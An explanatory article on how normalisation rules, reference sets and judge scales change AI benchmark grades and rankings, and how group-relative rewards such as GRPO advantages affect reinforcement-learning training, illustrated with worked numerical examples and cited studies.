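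The ratio also corrects for some errors by the evaluators. MLCommons designed them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less for the grades because the same bias affects the reference. The bias cancels completely if it multiplies every violation rate by the same factor, but only partly if the evaluators flag a fixed share of acceptable responses. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 4%, the reference's is 1%, and the evaluators catch every violation but also flag 2% of acceptable responses. The measured rates are about 5.9% and 3.0%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2 and the grade rises from Poor to Fair. Errors of this kind move all ratios closer to 1, which is graded Good.

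The highest grade, Excellent, is the exception to relative grading because it requires a violation rate of at most 0.1% regardless of how the reference performs. None of the 15 systems on MLCommons' results page achieved it. MLCommons also warns there that a good grade means a system's risk is no higher than that of accessible models, not that the system is free of risk. Anyone who needs to know how often a system gives unacceptable responses will need the violation rate as well as the grade.

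### Unstable rankings with the same systems

A ranking can also change when the list of systems stays the same, if the lead is too narrow for the amount of data. Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions and one gets three more right than the other. If they are ranked by average score, adding another system can't reverse their order, but removing four questions might. In the example with scores of 10, 10 and 10 against 12, 12 and 8, the order changed even though the scores were exact. More questions help show whether a narrow lead is real, but they don't stop new systems from changing a mean win rate.

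In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues separately measured how the choice of questions affects a ranking. They ranked models by pairwise majority on accuracy, time and length, keeping the models fixed and redrawing the MMLU questions at random. Where the original ranking had been consistent, the winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. A ranking that doesn't depend on which other models are entered can therefore still change with the questions.

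A system's rank also depends on the choice of tasks. When Perlitz and colleagues redrew HELM's 16 groups of tasks at random, leading systems swapped places with the system ranked just below them about 22% of the time. The rate fell to 14% when they counted each dataset separately instead of combining related ones into groups.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case from arena rankings, which order systems by the results of head-to-head comparisons between their answers. Removing a very small share of the comparisons could change which system came top. They looked for the most influential comparisons, so removing the same number at random would be unlikely to have the same effect. The result shows that the leading systems were almost level, and it does not depend on other systems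 joining or leaving the arena.

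## What happens to verdicts when the normalisation rule changes?

An operator who switches to a different normalisation rule can change an output's verdict even if its raw score and batch stay the same. Suppose an evaluator gives five outputs quality scores of 50, 52, 54, 56 and 98, where higher is better. The table shows the result under each of three rules for the output that scored 56.

| Rule | Result for the output | Verdict | Equivalent cut on the raw score |
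|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if above the median | 56, against a median of 54 | Pass | 54 |
| Pass if above the mean | z-score of −0.33 | Fail | 62 |
| Pass if above 0.5 on min–max | 0.125 | Fail | 74 |

Within one batch, each rule is equivalent to a cutoff on the raw score, and switching rules changes the verdict on any output between the two cutoffs. The cutoffs are far apart here because of the output that scored 98. If it had scored 58, the scores would be symmetrical and all three cutoffs would be 54, so the rules would give the same verdicts.

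If the operator also converts the cut to keep the old verdicts, the verdicts are guaranteed to match only in the batch used for the conversion. In this batch, the median has a z-score of −0.44, so "pass if z is above −0.44" gives the same verdicts as "pass if above the median". But in the batch with 58 instead of 98, the converted rule also passes the output that scored 54, which the median rule fails.

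### What each rule keeps

Ranks and percentiles keep only the order of the outputs, while z-scores and min–max scores also keep the relative sizes of the gaps. An operator can therefore calculate z-scores and ranks from the min–max scores of a whole batch, but cannot calculate z-scores or min–max scores from ranks alone. To recover the raw scores from min–max scores, the operator also needs the batch's lowest and highest raw scores.

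### Three reasons for a new published score

A published relative score can change because the raw scores, the batch or reference set, or the normalisation rule has changed, and all three can change between one report and the next. Suppose a company publishes an output's percentile in January and its min–max score in June. Between the two reports, the outputs it is compared with change, and a corrected marking raises its raw score from 56 to 60.

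| Raw score and neighbours | Percentile | Min–max |
|---|---|---|
| 56, among 50, 52, 54 and 98 | **0.75** (published in January) | 0.125 |
| 56, among 40, 52, 54 and 80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 60, among 40, 52, 54 and 80 | 0.75 | **0.50** (published in June) |

A reader who sees only the two published figures would think the output had got worse, although its raw score rose. Applying both rules to the same stored raw scores isolates the effect of the rule. Changing the rule lowers the normalised score by 0.625 on January's data and by 0.25 on June's, so there is no single figure for how much of the change the rule caused. The company can publish both rules' results for both dates instead of choosing one of these figures.

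If the company had kept only January's percentiles, it couldn't fill in the first row. Running the evaluator again may not help, because it may have changed too. Rescoring the anchors would reveal such a change, but only if the company had kept their old raw scores.

### New marking and new neighbours

The marking method can change raw scores a lot, even without a normalisation rule. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on one multiple-choice test when a program extracted its choice from its written answer, and 86.6% when the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the options.

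Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, marked the same answers in different ways. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A strict program checked each answer for a match with the reference answer, and an AI judge assessed it separately. The two methods' rankings of the models had a correlation of −0.273, which can't be distinguished from zero with only twelve models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict marking, but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it. Pall doesn't claim that either method is right. Strict marking suits a buyer whose software needs answers in an exact format, while the judge comes closer to measuring whether the content is correct. Because Pall released the answers and the judge's verdicts, anyone can test another marking rule without running the models again.

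Changing which systems are compared can change published scores even if no output is re-marked. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, gives the best model in each competition a 1 and the worst a 0, so adding a new worst model raises every other model's score except the best one's.

Some indexes fit all the results together and re-estimate old scores whenever new data arrive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model from the company Reflection, describes one such index. A judge compares candidate models' answers with those of six other models on 455 prompts. A statistical model then converts the wins into ratings, with GLM 5.2 fixed at 1,000. Beam's rating is about 1,044, so it should win about 56% of comparisons with GLM 5.2. Human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons.

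Suppose system A beats the fixed model in 60 of 100 comparisons, which gives it a rating of 1,070. A newcomer then wins 50 of 100 comparisons with each of them. Refitting the ratings lowers A's to about 1,047, although its earlier results haven't changed. This differs from min–max scoring because the newcomer's results are evidence that A and the fixed model are closer than their direct comparisons implied. The new rating may well be more accurate, but a reader can't compare it with a rating from an earlier fit without knowing which fit each came from.

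### Why HELM changed its rule

Stanford's HELM leaderboards have used two rules. For *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues considered averaging the scores but chose mean win rate. They thought averages were easy to understand but "dubious semantically", because the tasks used different metrics. They also acknowledged that a mean win rate means little by itself and depends on which models are compared.

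In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang switched from the mean win rate to the average score for a leaderboard launched in March 2025. They did so because a model's win rate depends on the other models, and because small differences on a task can reverse ranks and so have a large effect on the win rate. For example, if ten of the leaderboard's 22 models are within one percentage point of each other on a task, a model that gains one point might overtake all ten. Its win rate on that task would then rise by 48 points and its mean win rate over the five tasks by 9.5 points, but its average score would rise by only 0.2 points.

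The choice of tasks also made averaging easier to defend. HELM Lite combined measures as different as exact-match accuracy and a score for word overlap in translations. In HELM Capabilities, four of the five tasks are scored by some form of accuracy. The fifth, a dialogue test called WildBench, is scored from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues rescale those scores to between 0 and 1 using fixed endpoints. Averaging still assumes that 0.9 points on WildBench are worth as much as ten percentage points of accuracy elsewhere.

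Under the new rule, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Other models had the best scores on four of the five tasks, and Gemini led mainly because of its high score in competition mathematics. A larger lead on one task raises a model's average score but not its win rate. Comparing this ranking with HELM Lite's wouldn't isolate the effect of the new rule, because the tasks and models changed too. That would require calculating mean win rates from HELM Capabilities' own scores.

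The switch also has a cost, since Gordienko and colleagues found an average easier to rig than a mean win rate.

### Moving the reference

To compare versions of its model during development, Reflection combined many benchmarks into one score. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the normalisation rule as

z = (s − f)/(h − f),

where s is a model's raw score on a benchmark, f is the score of a lower reference model and h is the score of a stronger one. A model that matches the lower reference gets 0, and one that matches the upper reference gets 1. Reflection averaged these scores within categories such as safety and instruction-following, then averaged the categories. It replaced the upper reference with stronger models as development progressed, and the report warns that combined scores are directly comparable only under the same references.

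Updating a reference lowers every score and also changes how much each benchmark counts. One raw point adds 1/(h − f) to the normalised score, where h and f are the upper and lower reference scores, so a benchmark counts for less when its upper reference rises. In the following invented example, the lower reference scores 40 on both benchmarks.

| | Raw scores | Combined score with upper references of 60 and 60 | Combined score with upper references of 80 and 60 |
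|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 and 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 50 and 58 | 0.70 | 0.575 |

X leads before the update and Y leads afterwards, although their raw scores haven't changed. Reflection used its combined score as a target for improving the model, so a change like this could affect which version developers prefer. Its confidence intervals are calculated with the references fixed, so they don't cover this source of uncertainty.

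A different formula prevents such reversals. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), a paper on predicting the timing of events, divides a model's score on each dataset by the reference's score and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. For models A and B on D datasets, the ratio of their combined scores is

(∏ s_A/s_B)^(1/D),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the datasets. The reference has cancelled out, so a new one multiplies every model's combined score by the same factor and can't change their order. AILuminate's safety ratios keep their order for the same reason. However, the method needs positive scores and a meaningful zero, and a single score close to zero can dominate the result.

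### Fixed limits and changing weights

SecLens avoids moving references by using fixed caps for cost, speed and similar measures. But its final score, out of 100, also depends on weights for 12 to 16 measures, which differ for each of five roles, such as a security chief or a head of engineering. From the same test results, Qwen3-Coder gets 76.3 and an A for a head of engineering, but 45.2 and a D for a security chief. Halder and colleagues intend this difference, since the two roles need different things from a system.

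SecLens leaves out any measure that isn't available and divides by the total weight of the rest. Suppose a system averages 0.7 on measures with a total weight of 60 and 0.2 on tool-use measures with a weight of 20. Its score is 57.5, a C. In a test without tools, the same system would get 70, a B. Neither score depends on the other systems in the test, but the rule has changed, because SecLens now divides by 60 instead of 80.

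Some rankings hardly depend on such choices. *FinTrace* (2026) tests how well models use tools for financial tasks and averages nine measures. Replacing the average with a median or giving the AI-judged and computed measures equal weight caused only one swap each, in the middle of the ranking. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how prompts change models' register, uses a formula with four constants that the researchers set by judgement. The same four models stayed at the top under every combined formula they tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. These checks take almost no extra work once the raw scores exist. They do not show whether a system stays above a pass mark, because all the scores can fall while the ranking stays the same.

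A new rule can also be clearly better. Sun and colleagues compared two rules for F-Eval on the same models and responses, using about 300 test items that people had also scored. The average correlation with the human scores was 0.460 when they converted scores to standardised ranks and 0.797 when they used their own rule. Most of the benefit may come from keeping the distances between scores, not from their formula. On commonsense tasks, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.918 both without normalisation and under the new rule, compared with 0.706 for ranks.

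This normalisation rule still depends on other systems, because it sets the limits of each task's scale from the second-best and second-worst of the 13 models tested. The limits are published, so others can score later models on the same scale, but a different set of 13 models would have produced a different scale.

### Changing the scale the judge sees

A normalisation rule applied after scoring does not change the raw scores, but changing the scale in the judge's instructions can change the judgement itself. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 0.74 to 1.48. They then converted each score to a percentage of its scale's range. If the judge had used all the scales alike, the percentages would have matched apart from rounding. Instead, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10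 percentage points from those on the 0 to 5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

The most extreme results came from a further test with unusual endpoints. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most common score was 7.0, which converts to 80%. It gave this score to 58.5% of responses. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of responses the maximum, which converts to 100%. The judge apparently tended to give round numbers rather than the top of the scale. With a pass mark of 90%, many responses would pass on the scale from 0 to 5 and fail on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

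Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer reduced the problem more on some tasks than on others. On a set of mathematics problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended prompts, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Judges also differed widely in how much their scores moved. Switching from a 0–5 scale to a 0.74–1.48 scale moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, but 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

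The ranking was much more stable than the scores. Kim and colleagues compared eight models' responses on two benchmarks at six scales, and the order of the models never changed. But on the open-ended benchmark, raising the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average score by 9.8 points. An operator would notice this drop when using a pass mark, but might never notice it when only ranking systems.

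Stored raw scores can't show how a judge would have scored the same outputs on another scale. The operator has to run the judge on those outputs with both scales and compare the verdicts.

### Keeping the old rule or adopting a better one

A frozen rule makes scores from different dates comparable, but it can stop separating systems clearly. If every new system costs at most $0.01 per task, they all score between 0.98 and 1 for cost under SecLens's cap of $0.50. A cap of $0.02 would spread the scores out, but a system that costs $0.01 would drop from 0.98 to 0.50 even though its cost hadn't changed.

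Reflection's formula doesn't have this problem because it lets scores go above 1, so the old references could have continued to separate the models after the company chose a stronger target. An operator who has the raw scores can calculate results under both rules, using the old rule for trends and the new one for current decisions. It's safer to choose the new rule before seeing which systems it favours.

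For pass-or-fail decisions, the operator still has to pick one rule. Applying the old and new rules to a stored set of outputs shows which verdicts would change. Reviewers need to read only the outputs whose verdicts change, because both rules make the same mistakes on the rest. If the new verdicts are right more often than the old ones on the outputs they review, the new rule is more accurate on the whole stored set.

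## What does training on group-relative scores do to a model?

Developers also use scores to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes responses, an evaluator gives each one a score called a *reward*, and a training program adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. Many programs use relative scores, where the batch is a group of responses to the same prompt.

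### From rewards to advantages

The best-known method of this kind is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), from 2024. The model writes K responses to a prompt, often eight. If r_k is the reward of the k-th response, m the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, the response's *advantage* is

A_k = (r_k − m)/σ.

The advantage is the z-score from the earlier sections. The program makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Some versions subtract the group mean but don't divide by σ. Older methods train a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. Using the group mean instead saves memory.

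A response with a reward of 6 has an advantage of −1.34 if its group's rewards are 6, 7, 8 and 9, and +1.34 if they are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Training therefore makes the response less likely in the first group and more likely in the second.

Suppose the reward is a safety score from 0 to 1, and four unsafe responses score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the update reinforces the two least unsafe responses. *CoRPO* (2025) similarly criticizes GRPO for comparing a response with the other sampled responses rather than with a standard of correctness, on tasks with right and wrong answers.

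### Why the dependence often averages out

A good reply to this criticism is that training combines small updates from thousands of groups, so the average update is what matters, whereas a safety filter gives each output one verdict.

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and let s(y) = ∇log π(y) be the change to the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. Without division by σ, a response with reward r contributes (r − b)s(y) to the update, where b is the *baseline*, the number subtracted from the reward. If b doesn't depend on y, subtracting it changes the average update by −E[b] × E[s(y)]. The second factor is

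E[s(y)] = Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore has no effect on the average update.

The mean reward of the *other* responses is such a baseline, as long as each reward depends only on its own response. In the example, the other three rewards average 8 in one group and 4 in the other, so the response with a reward of 6 is 2 below that average in one group and 2 above it in the other. If the two groups are equally likely, these differences average to zero. The other responses therefore add noise to training but don't give the model a new goal.

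The reply also applies to the group of unsafe responses. Subtracting a fixed pass mark of 0.50 would discourage all four, but the average update over many groups would be the same as when subtracting the mean score of the other responses. Both rules make safer responses more likely. As these become common, the group mean rises, and the responses that once scored above it start to score below it. Neither rule can reinforce a safe response that the model never writes.

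GRPO includes the response's own reward in the mean, so the difference in the first group is −1.5 instead of −2, or three-quarters as large. In general, this multiplies the expected update by (K − 1)/K, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Since the factor is the same for every response, it acts like a slightly smaller step size.

The noise can still be a problem, because large errors in the update can make training unstable. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when the baseline is the mean reward of the other responses, the update is an average of reward differences between pairs of responses. Its error comes partly from sampling a limited number of responses per prompt and partly from sampling a limited number of prompts. Both parts are inversely proportional to the number of prompts. With a fixed total number of responses, however,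 larger groups mean fewer prompts, so *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* recommends adapting the group size to minimise the error.

An unreliable judge adds more noise. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often the advantage has the right sign for a response one standard deviation from its group's mean. If S is the variance of the true rewards in the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors, the probability is

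Φ(√S/√(1 − 1/K)).

With eight responses and S = 1, it is 86%. Random errors average out over many groups, but a judge's preference for a certain writing style doesn't. In tests on travel plans for eight people, rewriting a medium- or high-quality plan without changing its content produced 2.6 times as much variance in scores as rerunning the judges on the same text.

### Group scaling and batch scaling

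The baseline argument doesn't cover dividing by σ. This division keeps the sign and order of the advantages in a group but changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the model passes with probability p. In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update follows ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p) rather than of p. A one-percentage-point improvement on a prompt that the model passes 1% of the time then counts about five times as much as on one that it passes half the time.

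Small groups limit this effect when rewards are pass/fail. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, σ is between 0.33 and 0.50, so Li and colleagues conclude that dividing by σ is harmless for such rewards. With fractional rewards, σ has no such lower bound, as in the earlier example of a title suggested by one replier out of 40.

The alternative is *batch scaling*, which divides every advantage by one standard deviation, calculated over the responses to many prompts. Some methods also subtract the batch mean instead of the group mean, which gives nearly all responses to an easy prompt positive advantages. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for language models, presents this version alongside the group formula.

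*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for group scaling by proving that, under certain conditions, training converges faster with it than with subtracting the mean alone. The paper predicts that scaling helps while the prompts still differ widely, but helps little once the model has only a few similar prompts left to learn from.

Experiments have mostly found small differences between scaling methods. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference between group scaling, batch scaling and no scaling. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a study that includes simulated control tasks, dividing by σ changed the mean score by at most 0.003 except in one version of a pendulum task, where it did worse. Dividing by σ gives starting positions with almost no variation in reward as much weight as those the model could learn the most from.

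Li and colleagues compared group and batch scaling in October 2026, using their film recommendation systems. The table shows the percentage of people's suggestions that appeared in a 2-billion-parameter model's top 20 titles.

| What earns a reward | Group scaling | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A title that one randomly chosen replier suggested | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| Each title, by the share of repliers who suggested it | 22.53 | 21.95 |
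| A title that any replier suggested | 22.53 | 21.84 |

Group scaling was better by 0.5 to 0.7 points, but changing the reward made a larger difference. With the third reward, the advantage of group scaling disappeared in larger models. With the first, group scaling did better in six of ten combinations of model and dataset, with differences from −0.35 to +1.21 points. Most of these comparisons are between single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

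The second reward is fractional. One run that combined it with group scaling broke down after about 850 steps, but the same combination trained normally in a run that used a different model and controlled list length.

### Groups in which every response gets the same reward

If all the responses in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Some training programs discard these groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the groups that remain, assuming that rewards are pass/fail and that advantages are calculated by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

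With eight responses per group, every remaining group has at least one pass, so its pass rate is at least 12.5%. If the model passes a prompt only 5% of the time, the group mean is always too high and every advantage is too low. On average, the advantages are too low for prompts the model passes less than half the time, and too high for those it passes more than half the time. For a prompt with a true pass rate of 10%, the average pass rate in the remaining groups is 17.6%. The bias exists only in the remaining groups, and Yang and colleagues note that the average error over all groups is zero.

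They argue that the bias makes a model learn too little from hard prompts. But a discarded group would not have changed the model, so discarding it can't change the direction of the average update. For the prompt with a 10% pass rate, the update averaged over all groups is still exactly seven-eighths of the true gradient. Discarding does change the training goal if the program keeps drawing groups for the same prompt until one has both passes and failures. The prompt with a 10% pass rate then gets about 1.76 times its normal weight, while one with a 50% pass rate gets almost no extra weight.

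Yang and colleagues propose giving more weight to right answers on hard prompts and wrong answers on easy ones, and less to the rest. They judge difficulty by comparing a group's pass rate with a running estimate of the model's ability. The reweighting raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods. On one of the tests, a model gained 3.4 points on hard problems and roughly none on easier ones. These gains don't prove that the new weights worked by removing a bias, because extra weight on rare successes could also help a model whose advantages were unbiased.

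### When a reward depends on the other responses

The baseline argument fails when a response affects the rewards of other responses in its group. Some developers design rewards this way because reinforcement learning can make a model repeat one good response. They add a bonus for variety, and whether a response adds variety depends on the rest of its group.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove what happens under GRPO without division by σ. For a response y, let own(y) be its own expected reward and ext(y) the total expected reward of its neighbours. The average update reinforces responses according to

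own(y) + α × ext(y), where α = −1/(K − 1).

Maximising the group's average reward would require α = +1. Under GRPO, α is negative because a response that raises its neighbours' rewards also raises the mean subtracted from its own reward. The program therefore rewards a response for beating its neighbours, and lowering their rewards is one way to do that. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every response, so by the baseline argument it has no effect.

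The problem is clearest in groups of two. Suppose a response's reward is its quality multiplied by 1 + 2d, where d is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers of quality 0.8 each get a reward of 2.4, while two copies of one answer get 0.8 each. The rewards within each pair are equal, so all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about variety. If the qualities q₁ and q₂ differ, the first answer's advantage is (q₁ − q₂)(1 + 2d)/2, so variety only strengthens the preference for the better answer.

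In a group of K responses, where K is greater than two, a simple bonus for differing from the other responses keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight. This is a third with four responses, three-sevenths with eight, and always less than half. A developer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight. This doesn't work for groups of two, and it doesn't generally work when the bonus multiplies quality, as in the example.

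Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and the answers people in different countries gave. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so that its answers would match that country's distribution. The reward was twice the share of people who chose the answer, minus the share of neighbours that gave the same answer.

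Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and the model answers twice. If it answers A both times, each response earns 0.2 and both advantages are zero. If it answers A once and B once, A earns 1.2 and B earns 0.8, so the update favours A. Because no update favours B, the model ends up always answering A, for an average reward of 0.2. Answering A 60% of the time would earn an average of 0.52. By the paper's formula, GRPO would settle at 80% A with four responses and 73% with eight.

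The correction, Team-GRPO, sets a response's advantage to K times how much adding that response changes the group's mean reward. The table gives the model's error on 510 questions held out of training, measured as the sum of squared differences between its distribution of answers and people's. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
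| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two responses, training with GRPO more than doubled the model's error. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's answers were the same. GRPO also did worse than a baseline that ignored the group, which gave an error of 0.131. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores didn't help (the error was 0.508). The collapse is specific to groups of two, which are smaller than most developers use. With groups of eight, GRPO was slightly better than no training, but its error was still more than twice that of Team-GRPO.

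On NoveltyBench, a test of variety in open-ended answers, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. After training with a reward of quality times variety in groups of eight, it gave 3.51 under GRPO and 4.55 under Team-GRPO. Individual answers scored higher for quality under GRPO (9.07) than under Team-GRPO (8.70), so a test that scored one answer at a time would have favoured GRPO.

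Some group-dependent rewards cause no such loss. When the responses that solve a problem split one unit of reward between them, GRPO reaches the same optimum as Team-GRPO in exact calculations. For rewards based on pairs of responses, the correction adds little computation because it reuses comparisons the program has already made. If a judge scores the whole group together, the correction needs K more judge calls per group.

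An AI judge that scores a group of responses in one prompt can create the same problem by accident, because each response may affect the others' raw scores. If the responses are in random order, the theorem should apply, and training would favour responses that make the others look worse. Gao and colleagues did not test this case.

### The case for training on ranks

Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* that rewards should be *more* relative, for two reasons. With pass/fail rewards, more groups have all their scores tied as the model improves. In one of their runs, fewer than 40% of prompts still produced a mix of passes and fails late in training. Reward models avoid most ties, but a few extreme scores can dominate a group's mean and standard deviation.

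Their method ranks the responses in a group from 1 (best) to R (worst). The "pure" version gives the response with rank i a reward of (R − i)/(R − 1), so the best gets 1 and the worst 0. The "hybrid" version, for tasks with a checkable answer, adds a small bonus to the pass/fail reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × tanh(R/i − 1).

Four correct answers then earn about 1.10, 1.08, 1.03 and 1.00 instead of tying at 1. The last two are below the mean, so the program would discourage them even though they are correct. Niu and colleagues limit this by setting a floor of −0.001 on the advantages of correct answers and a ceiling of +0.001 on the advantages of wrong ones.

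The ranks come from a model given four responses in one prompt, another case of in-context batching. On tasks with checkable answers, the method re-sorts the ranked responses to put correct ones first and shorter ones ahead of longer ones.

The table gives average scores on eight mathematics tests and two logic tests for two models.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Hybrid | Pure rank |
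|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 52.3 | 53.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, logic | 7.4 | 12.5 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 61.6 | 62.9 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, logic | 32.4 | 54.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

The ranking methods also used a second model's judgement of quality and a preference for short answers, so these gains don't show that ranks alone help. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out tied groups, scored 64.2 and 63.3 with the larger model, slightly above the pure version.

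Niu and colleagues isolated the effect better in a writing test. They trained a small model on the scores of each of two existing reward models, then repeated the training with those scores converted to ranks. With ranks, its WritingBench score rose from 72.88 to 73.64 for one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 for the other. Training with their own ranking model brought the score to 81.33, but that model had different training data from the other two, so reading responses together may explain only part of the gain.

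Ranks are also group-dependent rewards. When the reward is the rank alone, the average in every group is 0.5, so one response can gain only if another loses. This does little harm if the ranks come from stable scores, because a response still ranks higher by scoring higher. But because the average reward never changes during training, a developer can't use it to tell whether the model is becoming safer. The percentiles that Matrenok and colleagues calculate against stored responses don't have this problem, because a better model's responses outscore more of the stored ones.

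The ceiling on wrong answers could also stop a program from reinforcing the least unsafe response in a group where every response is unsafe. The program would need a fixed threshold to identify unsafe responses. The average update would also no longer match the one in the baseline argument, because the ceiling removes some positive advantages and leaves the negative ones.
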